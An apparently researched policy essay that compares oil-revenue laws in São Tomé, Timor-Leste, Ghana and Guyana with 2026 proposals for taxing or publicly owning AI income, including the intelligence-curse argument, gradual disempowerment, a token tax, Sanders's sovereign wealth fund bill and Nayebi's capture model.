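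São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off the coast of Central Africa, passed its oil revenue management law at the end of 2004. The assembly adopted it unanimously, according to Offshore's *São Tomé and Príncipe Enacts oil revenue management law* (2005). The law's preamble states that the country will soon start to receive oil revenue.

*Sao Tome and Principe Enacts Oil Revenue Law* (Bell and Faria, 2005) calls the law exemplary. All oil payments go into a fund at an international bank, and the government can make one withdrawal a year, limited to preserve the country's oil wealth. An article published by the law firm Hogan Lovells adds that any act breaking the law is void and that the oversight commission includes members of the opposition and civil society.

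São Tomé signed its first contract with a foreign oil company in 1997, but GlobaLex's *São Tomé and Príncipe Legal System and Research* reports that nobody has found an oil deposit worth developing. The fund has handled little more than the fees companies paid for the right to explore. The law remains in force, but no government has had access to billions of dollars and a reason to break it.

The law also could not prevent trouble caused by expectations alone, because rules about withdrawals do not stop politicians from making promises or competing for control of future income. *The Presource Curse in Africa* (Frynas, 2020) includes São Tomé among the countries where the prospect of revenue had harmful effects.

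### Timor-Leste: a limit with an exit

Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, and its main field, Bayu-Undan, started producing in 2004. Parliament passed the Petroleum Fund Law unanimously in 2005, about eighteen months after production began but before most of the revenue arrived. All petroleum revenue goes into the fund, and the government can take money out only through a budget that parliament approves. The benchmark for withdrawals is 3 per cent a year of the country's petroleum wealth, which includes the fund and the expected income from oil and gas still in the ground.

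The government may withdraw more than the benchmark if it explains to parliament why this is in the country's long-term interest. In 2008 it tried to withdraw more without a proper explanation, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it. Withdrawals that year stayed within the benchmark. Since then governments have supplied the explanation, parliament has accepted it, and withdrawals have exceeded the benchmark in most years. For 2024 parliament authorised about $1.4 billion, when the benchmark was about $520 million.

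The fund still held around $18 billion at the end of 2024, a large sum for a country of about 1.4 million people. But Bayu-Undan stopped producing in 2025, and at recent rates of spending the fund could run out in the 2030s. The law has worked well for recording and protecting the money, but it has been a weak limit on spending. Some of the extra spending may have been justified, because the violence of 1999 had destroyed much of the country's infrastructure.

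### Ghana: saving and borrowing at once

Ghana passed its Petroleum Revenue Management Act in 2011, a few months after its first oil. The act lets the government put up to 70 per cent of expected revenue into the budget, and officials calculate that revenue from a seven-year average of prices. The rest goes into one fund for bad years and another for future generations. A committee that includes representatives of trade unions, journalists and traditional chiefs publishes reports on how the government uses the money, but cannot punish anyone.

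Governments have largely made the deposits, but they have also used the law's flexibility, for instance by setting a low cap on the fund for bad years and spending the excess. The committee has complained that a subsidiary of the state oil company kept more than $300 million that should have gone through the official account. In 2025 a new government had the law amended to direct the budget's share of the revenue to infrastructure.

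The saving did little for Ghana's finances because the law did not limit total borrowing. The Natural Resource Governance Institute points out that Ghana was saving oil money at low interest rates while borrowing at high ones. A government that earns 2 per cent on savings of $484 million and pays 8 per cent on its bonds could gain $29 million a year by using the savings to reduce its debt. Governments have reasons to keep some cash for emergencies, but Ghana would have needed far more than $484 million to avoid its default.

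### Guyana: rules that change with the majority

ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana in 2015 and began production in December 2019. Parliament had passed a Natural Resource Fund Act in January of that year, with limits on withdrawals meant to make the money last. But the government had just lost a vote of no confidence, and the opposition stayed away from the debate. The opposition won power in 2020 and replaced the law at the end of 2021, before any government had withdrawn money under it.

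The second law let the government take all of the first $500 million the fund received the previous year, and a falling share of each further $500 million. In 2024 parliament raised the limits, and the government can now take all of the first $1 billion and 95 per cent of the second $1 billion.

| If the fund received $1.6 billion the year before | Maximum withdrawal | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|
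| Law of 2021 | $1.15 billion | $0.45 billion |
| After the 2024 amendment | $1.57 billion | $0.03 billion |

Guyana withdrew about $1.6 billion from its oil fund in 2024 and budgeted withdrawals of nearly $2.5 billion for 2025. Both amounts were within the legal limits because parliament had already raised those limits. The fund held about $3.1 billion at the end of 2024. Guyana is growing very fast and needs roads, power and hospitals, so spending most of the money now could turn out well. But the limits no longer do much to restrain a government with a parliamentary majority.

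### Why some laws lasted

| Country | Law compared with first oil | Support when passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | Four years before | Condition of World Bank support | Rewritten after two and a half years of oil |
| Guyana, first law | Eleven months before | Government only | Replaced before any withdrawal |
| São Tomé | No oil yet | Unanimous | In force, hardly tested |
| Ghana | A few months after | Broad public consultation | In force, outweighed by borrowing |
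| Timor-Leste | About eighteen months after | Unanimous | In force, benchmark usually exceeded |

The two laws passed before production began did not survive, and the two passed shortly afterwards did. This is the opposite of what the early-rules claim predicts, though four cases could easily fall this way by chance. All four count as early if the milestone is large revenue instead of the start of production. Norway's fund law was late by either standard and has held up better than any of them.

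Domestic support is a better guide to which laws lasted. The laws in Timor-Leste and Ghana have survived several changes of government, while Guyana's first law did not survive one. The strongest supporters of Chad's law were in Washington. A government trying to protect a future windfall may therefore do better to spend an extra year persuading the opposition than to pass a law quickly on its own. But such agreement may also restrain spending by itself, regardless of the law's terms.

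Independent enforcement has been rare. The clearest example is the ruling in Timor-Leste, but it only required the government to follow the correct procedure the next time. The committees in Chad and Ghana could tell the public what had happened but could not prevent it. None of these countries made its savings as hard to spend as Alaska did when it protected its fund's principal in its constitution.

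The penalty for breaking a rule also has to grow with the windfall. The World Bank loans that Chad risked losing were small compared with the billions it was about to earn from oil. Guyana's government risked almost nothing, because it could change the rule by an ordinary vote.

Whether a law survived can be a misleading measure of its success, because governments rarely need to break a law that allows exceptions. Chad's government had to either obey its law's detailed percentages or openly defy them, while governments in Timor-Leste could legally exceed the benchmark. A fair measure would compare a country's savings, minus its borrowing, with what it would have saved without the law. These few well-known cases are not enough to make that comparison, and they leave out any obscure laws that governments quietly obeyed or forgot.

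Most of these rules also took effect too late, because they applied only to oil money that had already arrived. Ghana's worst problems came from its bonds, and Mozambique's came from loans taken out years before its new offshore fields exported any gas. Cust and Mihalyi recommend building public agreement on limits to the whole budget before the revenue arrives. A limit on total debt would apply from the day of the discovery, as it did in Brazil's towns, but a national government has no federal treasury above it to enforce it.

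## How far income from AI resembles income from oil

The clearest harm from oil is to tax collection in countries whose rulers face few constraints. Some writers expect AI to do similar harm on a larger scale, because it could replace people's work as well as the taxes they pay.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine call this prospect the *intelligence curse*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

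1. AI learns to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. In their example, a system in 2030 does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs.
2. Competition forces firms to use it. They stop hiring juniors, then lay off staff one layer at a time, up to senior management.
3. Income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land.
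4. States come to live on taxes from those owners.
5. States build schools and courts, and firms pay good salaries, largely because productive people bring in taxes and profits. Once people stop doing so, the investment stops.
6. People who have no money and whose work nobody needs cannot bargain for anything better.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one they see in oil states. Oil runs out, so a government like Saudi Arabia's has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. A government living on income from AI would lack that reason, because AI keeps improving and does not run out.

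The first three steps are forecasts about technology and jobs, which the history of oil cannot test. *The Intelligence Curse* uses oil as evidence for the fifth step, but its examples are mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths alone in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand.

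The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So a government may invest in people who bring it no revenue if it needs something else from them. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt, and that a ruler who shares money under pressure can stop later.

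*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI usage, uses the same comparison to support a version of the delay claim. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. But it wrongly places Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

Drago and Laine also contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. This comparison is open to the same objection as the one between Norway and Nigeria, because the two countries also differ in war, colonial rule and earlier wealth. The essay's figures strengthen the objection. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of the Congo's, so dependence on resource revenue cannot explain why their people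 live so differently.

These figures also cast doubt on the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They write that the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo than like the average for OECD countries, where corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022. Norway would have met that test while it was still paying for good schools and hospitals.

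Drago and Laine cite Karl for the mechanism. She argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes the kind of state it becomes, and that countries that depend on the same export develop similar states unless substantial state-building came first. Her argument is better than a comparison of two countries because it explains how the money could change a government's behaviour. But it cannot settle whether earlier state-building protects a country, since that is part of what she is arguing for.

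### Gradual disempowerment

States need their citizens for more than taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) discusses how people also keep a state tied to their interests by staffing its police and army and by writing, interpreting and enforcing its laws. Oil income replaces only their taxes, so an oil-rich dictator still needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could eventually replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

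This can happen without anyone planning it. A government may automate its army because a rival has done so, or automate its offices because software costs less than clerks and doesn't form factions. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while politicians increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate and how to word it. Citizens might have less influence than before even if they are richer.

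Sharing out the money might not restore citizens' influence over the state. If taxes on AI fund a basic income for everyone, citizens will depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a policy would solve an economic problem by making people rely more on politics, just when their influence over politics was weakening.

The paper describes plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure how much each kind of dependence protects people. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most don't work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that younger people staff the institutions that make those votes count, and that everyone would be in the pensioners' position if AI did all the work.

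### Five differences from oil

Some of the income from AI already exists, and it differs from oil income in ways that affect how much early institutions matter.

| Feature | Oil | AI | Value of early institutions, compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Usually the state | Private companies | Lower for limits on rulers, higher for tax offices |
| Mobility | Fields cannot move | Rights to models can move, data centres mostly cannot | Higher for rules on cross-border payments |
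| Other taxes | Oil adds to them | AI may erode taxes on work | Higher |
| Concentration | A few sites | A few companies | Similar, but lower if competition spreads the gains |
| Starting date | Discovery | None that everyone accepts | Higher for general institutions, lower for detailed windfall rules |

Outside the West, governments have taken most of the profit from oil since the 1970s, whereas profits from AI go to companies first. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses 14.5 per cent as the effective rate of US federal corporate tax. The chip designer Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the three months to late October 2026. At that tax rate, the US government would receive about $11 billion of it.

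A ruler therefore cannot rely on AI income without an office that can tax companies, and probably has to keep taxing other people too. This should give countries more time to build limits on their rulers than they had with oil. But the companies that hold the money can use it to influence the rules, much as oil companies' lawyers helped draft Venezuela's 1922 oil law.

Nayebi's model estimates how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of AI income could pay for a transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. With everything else fixed, this threshold is proportional to Θ^(−0.66), where Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures. If Θ is 14.5 per cent, automated tasks would have to become about 5.6 times as productive as today. If Θ is 33 per cent, 3.2 times is enough. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because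 Nayebi assumes that operating costs absorb 60 per cent of the income and that machines can do a fixed 42 per cent of tasks. Still, better tax collection can substitute for a good deal of technical progress.

An oil field can't move, so a government that begins with generous terms can tighten them later, as Norway and Botswana did. But a company can assign the rights to an AI model to a foreign subsidiary, which then charges licence fees to users everywhere else. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain whose AI belongs to foreigners. In the model, AI rent equal to about an eighth of output leaves the country as a licence fee, and taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing capture little of it. Foreigners end up owning about 70 per cent of the country's capital.

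These numbers come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but a government's bargaining power over a mobile asset, unlike its power over an oil well, does not grow with time. Data centres and chip factories are more like oil wells, since companies cannot easily move them once built. Governments can therefore revise taxes on local facilities later, but they have more reason to settle early how they will treat payments that cross a border.

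Oil revenue comes on top of existing taxes, and a government can choose whether to cut them. AI could reduce revenue from taxes on work without any government choosing to cut those taxes. According to Wossnig, tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing a worker in the OECD. In Drago and Laine's example, an employee who costs $50,000 would bring in about $17,000 of tax. If AI does the job for $10,000, the firm saves $40,000. A 14.5 per cent tax on this saving raises $5,800, and the AI company owes at most another $1,450, so tax revenue from the job falls by more than half.

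This assumes that the employee does not find other work. If the employee moves to a similar job, the state keeps the $17,000 and also gains the new tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses the lost payroll taxes, while *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects growth to enlarge the tax base and pay for more public goods. Both could be right, but about different countries or decades. Nayebi notes that many companies still use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and Wossnig describes the evidence of economy-wide job losses as mixed.

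A state that loses labour taxes and collects little from AI becomes poor and badly needs taxpayers, unlike a rentier state. The intelligence curse requires both that people stop funding the state and that income from AI starts to fund it. Early investment in taxation matters more for a government that risks losing labour taxes without gaining income from AI than it did for oil states, which had the money to hire tax inspectors if they chose to.

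In Masi and colleagues' study, only resources extracted at a few sites harmed taxation, and AI profits are currently just as concentrated. South Korea's two main memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, were on course to raise their profits from 90 trillion won to over 600 trillion won in 2026, according to The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026). A government can easily tax two companies and come to depend on them.

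Nayebi points out that concentration also enlarges the profits available to tax, though it leaves customers dependent on a few suppliers. If competition pushed down the price of AI, most of the gain would go to the many firms and people who use it. Income from AI would then be less like income from oil, and the case for special institutions would be weaker.

The AI windfall is harder to date than an oil discovery, which a company can announce on a particular day with an estimate of how much oil is there. A researcher could date the AI windfall from the first powerful language models, from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or from the first year in which a government collected much more tax because of AI. The size of the windfall is also a guess. Wossnig's scenarios for AI rent range from an eighth of output to nearly half.

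Without a clear date for when AI income begins, nobody can properly test whether institutions built beforehand predict outcomes, and governments may not notice that their time to prepare is running out. A savings law that fixes amounts in advance could set them far too low or too high, as happened with Chad's law when oil revenue soared. Courts, auditors and tax offices are useful however the money arrives, so the uncertainty favours building them first. Governments may also get several chances to correct mistakes, because AI income could come in waves.

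### The stage AI income has reached

In late 2026, AI suppliers are making unusually large profits while some of their biggest customers are spending more cash than they take in. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and it kept about $67 of every $100 of sales as operating income. Much of that income is probably rent, since few companies in competitive industries have margins close to Nvidia's.

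Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, made capital investments of $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Its business generated about $42 billion in cash, so its *free cash flow*, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion from shareholders to help pay for the expansion. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

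Neither company is close to running out of money. Alphabet had operating income of $40.6 billion, and Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But the figures show where some of the chipmakers' profits come from. Makers of drilling rigs can do very well while oil companies develop a field, long before anyone knows what it will earn. Similarly, part of today's AI rent comes from investors who expect large profits later. Phillips concludes that the boom depends on their willingness to keep paying.

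South Korea's government already receives revenue from AI. Analysts cited by The Edge Singapore in July 2026 estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix could together owe more than 100 trillion won a year in corporate tax, about as much as the government had expected from all companies in 2026. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) gives the 2027 budget as 825 trillion won, 13.3 per cent more than the original 2026 budget. The two companies' tax would cover about an eighth of that, which would count as large revenue by the standard used for Corvania, the invented oil country, of a tenth of state income.

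In August, the South Korean government planned to put the extra tax revenue into a fund of at least 100 trillion won (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026). By December, it expected the fund to hold at least 200 trillion (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). South Korea is therefore writing its windfall rules after the money has begun to arrive, as Norway did.

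It is unclear how long the money will last. In The Star's *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom* (2026), the presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom suggests that the country may be moving towards a "technology monopoly economy" with sustained excess profits. But chip prices have risen and collapsed many times, and a government that treated a boom as permanent could repeat Ghana's mistakes. This income is also not yet the kind that Drago and Laine fear, because South Korea earns it from hardware that its own engineers and factory workers make, and the government still has good reasons to educate them.

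Countries are at different stages. South Korea has large public revenue from AI. The United States has huge private profits from AI, but they still contribute only a small part of government revenue. Most other countries have AI services but little AI rent.

### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

The United States and South Korea had capable tax offices, courts and elected governments before AI profits arrived. They resemble Norway more than Nigeria in this respect, so the oil evidence gives little reason to expect an ordinary resource curse in either. Wossnig thinks the main problem for a country that owns AI is how a small group of domestic owners shares the gains with everyone else. State capacity alone does not solve this. The United States can collect taxes, but the effective rate Nayebi uses is well below the 33 per cent at which his model shows most of the benefit.

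Countries that import AI have almost the opposite problem. They may lose taxes on work while the rent goes abroad, and studies of oil windfalls are of little use to a country that never receives one. A town whose main factory has closed may be a better comparison than an oil exporter like Nigeria. Britain has tax inspectors who can examine what companies pay to foreign AI suppliers, but a country with a weak tax office may not know how much money is leaving.

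Many poor countries collect little tax on wages, so they have less revenue to lose at first. But they would lack a source of income like the diamonds that helped Botswana's government develop after independence. Unlike oil states, which could afford to build a tax system but had little reason to, AI importers may need one and lack the money to build it.

### Effects on the administration itself

AI can do some of the work of officials, whereas oil can only pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might bring more efficient services, higher tax revenue and less petty corruption. For example, a tax office that can check only one company in fifty by hand might use AI to compare every company's invoices with its customers' records. The office would still need reliable records and someone willing to pursue the president's friends. But if such systems work, state capacity could become easier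 to build after a windfall, which would weaken the delay claim for tax offices and record-keeping.

AI may weaken limits on rulers. A court can question an official about a decision, but an AI system's reasons may be too complicated for people to review without help from another AI system. A ruler who needs fewer officials and soldiers also has fewer people who might refuse an order or report a crime. Kulveit and colleagues warn that oversight boards could continue to exist formally without really controlling the systems that carry out policy.

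Wiens argues that elections established before a country has oil income keep its ruler dependent on citizens afterwards. This protection relies on soldiers and officials who would refuse to help the ruler cancel an election. If a government replaces them with AI before deciding who may give the systems orders and who can stop them, even a country with institutions as old as Norway's could lose that protection.

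## Taxes, public funds and ownership stakes for AI

A government that wants the public to share in income from AI needs a legal claim to some of that income, such as a tax or a block of shares. It can also set a rule for how much to save, and it can pay some of the money directly to citizens. Norway claimed its seabed in 1963 and passed its savings law in 1990, and it has never paid its citizens an oil dividend. Most proposals for AI combine a claim, a fund and a payment, although the evidence from oil differs for each.

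### Half of every large AI company

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. Once a company takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, it would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and hand them to a public fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve.

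The Act covers data centres, chips, advanced robots and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from any other businesses. A company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent of its shares instead of 50 per cent.

A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would vote the government's shares and appoint company directors to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, even at the expense of profits. Each year, Congress would decide how to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value.

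A press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for 342 million people. But the fund would own shares, and under the bill no payout may require it to sell them. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because half would go to their other shareholders. This is more than twice Nvidia's annual operating income at its latest quarterly rate. The commission could choose to sell shares, but the public would then own less than half of the companies.

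The bill has no special protection against repeal, so a later Congress could abolish the fund or reduce its payments by passing an ordinary law.

In June the bill had no official cosponsors, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

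### Other proposals from Washington and the companies

President Trump has also said he wants the public to own part of the AI industry. In early June he told reporters that he favoured a "partnership" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Two weeks later the White House had still not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the stake. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

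A later Congress could reduce a fund's payout by an ordinary vote, but it would find it much harder to take back shares held in personal accounts in citizens' own names. Accounts for children, however, would do little for a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI.

In a policy document of 6 April, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns to citizens. According to The Decoder, the document leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to decide who would finance the fund. OpenAI also suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On its web page for the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

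OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to a July report covered in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). This would be a gift from one company rather than a rule for the whole industry.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more cautious about timing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments first measure job losses and pay employers to keep or retrain workers. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, they could then give everyone a capital account or finance a basic income from taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions sovereign wealth funds only as a response to unprecedented unemployment. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the companies that have proposed such a fund,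 but an earlier Anthropic page presents it as one of several ideas that do not necessarily represent the company's position.

The oldest of these proposals is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues published in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so the company would have to earn about $1.2 trillion, roughly four times what Nvidia earns now. A company gives up almost nothing by signing while such profits seem remote, which is the usual argument for making rules early. But someone would later have to enforce the contract against one of the richest companies in history, and the World Bank could not hold even Chad to an early promise once the country's oil revenue had outgrown the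 Bank's loans.

| Proposal | Who holds the claim | What triggers payment | Who controls spending | Protection from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Federal fund | $200 million a year in AI revenue | Congress | None beyond ordinary law |
| Trump administration | Undecided: a fund or personal accounts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though accounts would be harder to reverse |
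| OpenAI's fund | Public fund for all citizens | Not stated | Returns go to citizens | Not stated |
| Amodei's essay | Government, through taxes, or citizens, through accounts | Large, lasting job losses | Not stated | Not stated |
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract names | Extreme profits | Left open, for the benefit of humanity | Contract law |

Most of these proposals are vague about repeal, and several early oil laws failed through repeal. South Korea has gone further than any of these proposals with its planned Future Fund, using only ordinary corporate tax.

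### A tax on tokens

*Position*, the 2026 paper on taxing AI use, proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. AI companies often charge customers by the token, so the tax could be a percentage of the bill, such as 10 per cent. Each country would tax AI use by its own customers, so even a country with no AI companies would collect some revenue.

Cloud companies would check an AI company's token counts against their own records. If they could not confirm a count, they would charge a standard rate for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price so that companies gain nothing by understating their sales. Auditors would inspect the model itself only as a last resort. The first two methods still need research, and a company that runs an open model on its own machines could avoid all three.

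The design has two further problems. The tax applies only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so an accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used. The tax would miss much of the AI use that could reduce revenue from taxes on wages. The proposed tax is also a percentage of the price, so if greater efficiency halves the price of a thousand tokens, revenue from them halves too. This weakens the argument in *Position* that a token tax would raise steadier revenue than a tax on computation because a more efficient model still produces the same number of tokens.

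The paper argues that the tax should be passed early because governments will lose their reason to look after citizens once most of their revenue comes from AI instead of workers. But a government in that position would already be taxing AI successfully and would have strong reason to continue. Oil states kept collecting oil revenue, but some neglected to tax their citizens and answer to them.

The evidence for the delay claim is about those neglected institutions. Wiens's theory is about new limits on rulers, and Cassidy's results are about ordinary taxes that failed to keep up with the economy. Together they suggest protecting elections, courts and ordinary taxes before the state depends on AI revenue, and perhaps giving citizens a legal right to part of the money. Neither the theory nor the results suggest that a government will be unable to tax AI later.

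An early token tax could even bring about that dependence sooner, because it gives the state revenue that does not come from people's work. The risk is smaller than with oil, because consumers need incomes to buy AI services. A government that relies on a consumption tax therefore still has some reason to care whether they are poor.

A better argument for acting early is that countries may find it easier to resist American pressure before their hospitals and public offices depend on American AI. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and it could do the same over AI. *Position* suggests that countries act in groups to resist such pressure. The history of oil is little guide to the effects of such dependence, because an oil company could not take the oilfield away when a government raised taxes.

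The paper also suggests collecting the tax only after AI has begun to transform profits or growth. Parliament would then pass the law early but delay collection, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute whether the transformation had begun. A numerical trigger, like the revenue threshold in Sanders's bill, would be easier to enforce.

### How much of the income governments need to capture

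Nayebi offers a way to compare taxes and ownership stakes. His measure of public capture, Θ, adds up taxes, royalties, licence fees and returns on publicly owned shares, subtracts subsidies to AI, and divides the result by the capital income that AI earns. If AI earned its owners $1 trillion, and a government received $180 billion in taxes and $20 billion in dividends but paid $50 billion in subsidies, Θ would be 15 per cent.

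With several of his terms combined into S, the formula for how productive AI must become to fund a given transfer is:

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × S)]^σ

- γ* is the required productivity of automated tasks, compared with automation before AI.
- b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP, here 0.11.
- c is the share of AI income that goes on operating costs and compliance, here 0.60.
- S is the income from automated tasks as a share of GDP when γ is 1. Nayebi's figures imply about 0.14.
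- σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, here 0.66.

With Θ at 14.5 per cent, his estimate for the United States, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Automated tasks bring in 14 per cent of GDP, and costs take 60 per cent of that, which leaves 5.6 per cent.
2. The government captures 14.5 per cent of the remainder, or 0.82 per cent of GDP.
3. The transfer costs 11 per cent of GDP, about 13.5 times as much.
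4. In the model, doubling the productivity of automated tasks raises their share of GDP almost threefold, so productivity has to rise by 13.5^0.66, or about 5.6 times.

This result cannot be right, because a 13.5-fold rise in income from automated tasks would take it from 14 per cent of GDP to 190 per cent. Even if automated tasks earned all of GDP, the government would collect only 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs, or 5.8 per cent of GDP. On these assumptions, no amount of technical progress would pay for the transfer at the current rate of capture.

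The smallest Θ that could pay for it is 0.11 / 0.40, or 27.5 per cent. Nayebi's other main case, with Θ at 33 per cent, is above this minimum. In that case, productivity would have to rise 3.2 times and automated tasks would earn 83 per cent of GDP, which is possible but would make the economy very different.

| Illustration | Θ | Can it pay for the transfer at any level of AI productivity? |
|---|---|---|
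| United Arab Emirates, corporate tax rate | 9% | No |
| United States, effective federal corporate tax | 14.5% | No |
| Same, plus a 5 per cent public stake in every AI company | 18.8% | No |
| Norway, business tax rate | 22% | No |
| Japan, rate for large companies | 29.7% | Yes |
| United States, plus a 50 per cent public stake | 57.3% | Yes |

The rows for public stakes assume that companies pay tax first and then distribute all their remaining profits. A 5 per cent stake therefore adds 5 per cent of the 85.5 per cent of profits left after tax, or 4.3 points. If every AI company made the gift that OpenAI reportedly discussed, the government would gain about as much as from raising the effective tax rate on their profits by 4.3 points. The tax rates are only rough guides to Θ, because the Emirates also own large investment funds and companies often avoid part of the official rate.

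Nayebi concludes that countries with low capture should raise it early, starting with tax enforcement, because they cannot rely on better AI to make up the difference. Countries already near 33 per cent would gain more from measuring AI's effects, promoting competition and helping workers adjust. He also recommends making companies disclose where they earn AI income, so that tax offices can find it. The corrected arithmetic strengthens the case for raising low capture early, since a country below the minimum could not pay for the transfer until it did so.

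But a government could meet that requirement long after the AI windfall begins. The model includes no politics, and increasing capture in it is no harder in 2035 than in 2027. Nayebi warns that profits and contracts may become entrenched, which is plausible, but he does not model this. The size of the transfer is also a choice. A transfer costing 5 per cent of GDP would be possible at the current American rate, though automated tasks would still have to earn 86 per cent of GDP.

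### The case against public stakes

Norway could claim its oil before anyone had found it, but AI companies already have owners. Much of their value also depends on engineers who can resign and investors who can put their money elsewhere. Sanders argues that AI is still a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art, code and research. That is a reason to give the public a share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. People in many countries produced that material, and Nayebi points out that the country where a company is based is not the only one with a fair claim to its profits.

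The bill would also make it expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $100 million of new shares. The company is now worth $1,100 million and the fund's half is worth $550 million, so the fund has gained $50 million without paying anything, and the other existing owners have lost $50 million. Under this rule, Alphabet's recent sale of $84.8 billion of shares would have cost its private owners about $42 billion. Companies would probably borrow instead, which would make them more fragile if AI profits disappointed.

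The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from June 2026, which reflect profits investors hope for as well as profits the companies already earn. A payout of 5 per cent of market value would therefore spend some of the expected windfall before it arrives, much as Ghana did with its oil. If share prices halved, the payment would fall from about $1,020 to $510, possibly during a recession, when people would need it most. Citizens who had come to rely on the payments would lose income, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares and Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. A fund that also held other investments, like the one OpenAI suggests, would be safer.

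A government that owns AI companies may also regulate them less strictly. Abdullahi raises this conflict of interest over OpenAI's reported offer. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Payments to citizens could make the conflict worse. If a safety rule delayed new models and reduced AI share prices by 10 per cent, each citizen's $1,000 payment would fall by $100, and opponents of the rule could tell every voter how much it had cost them.

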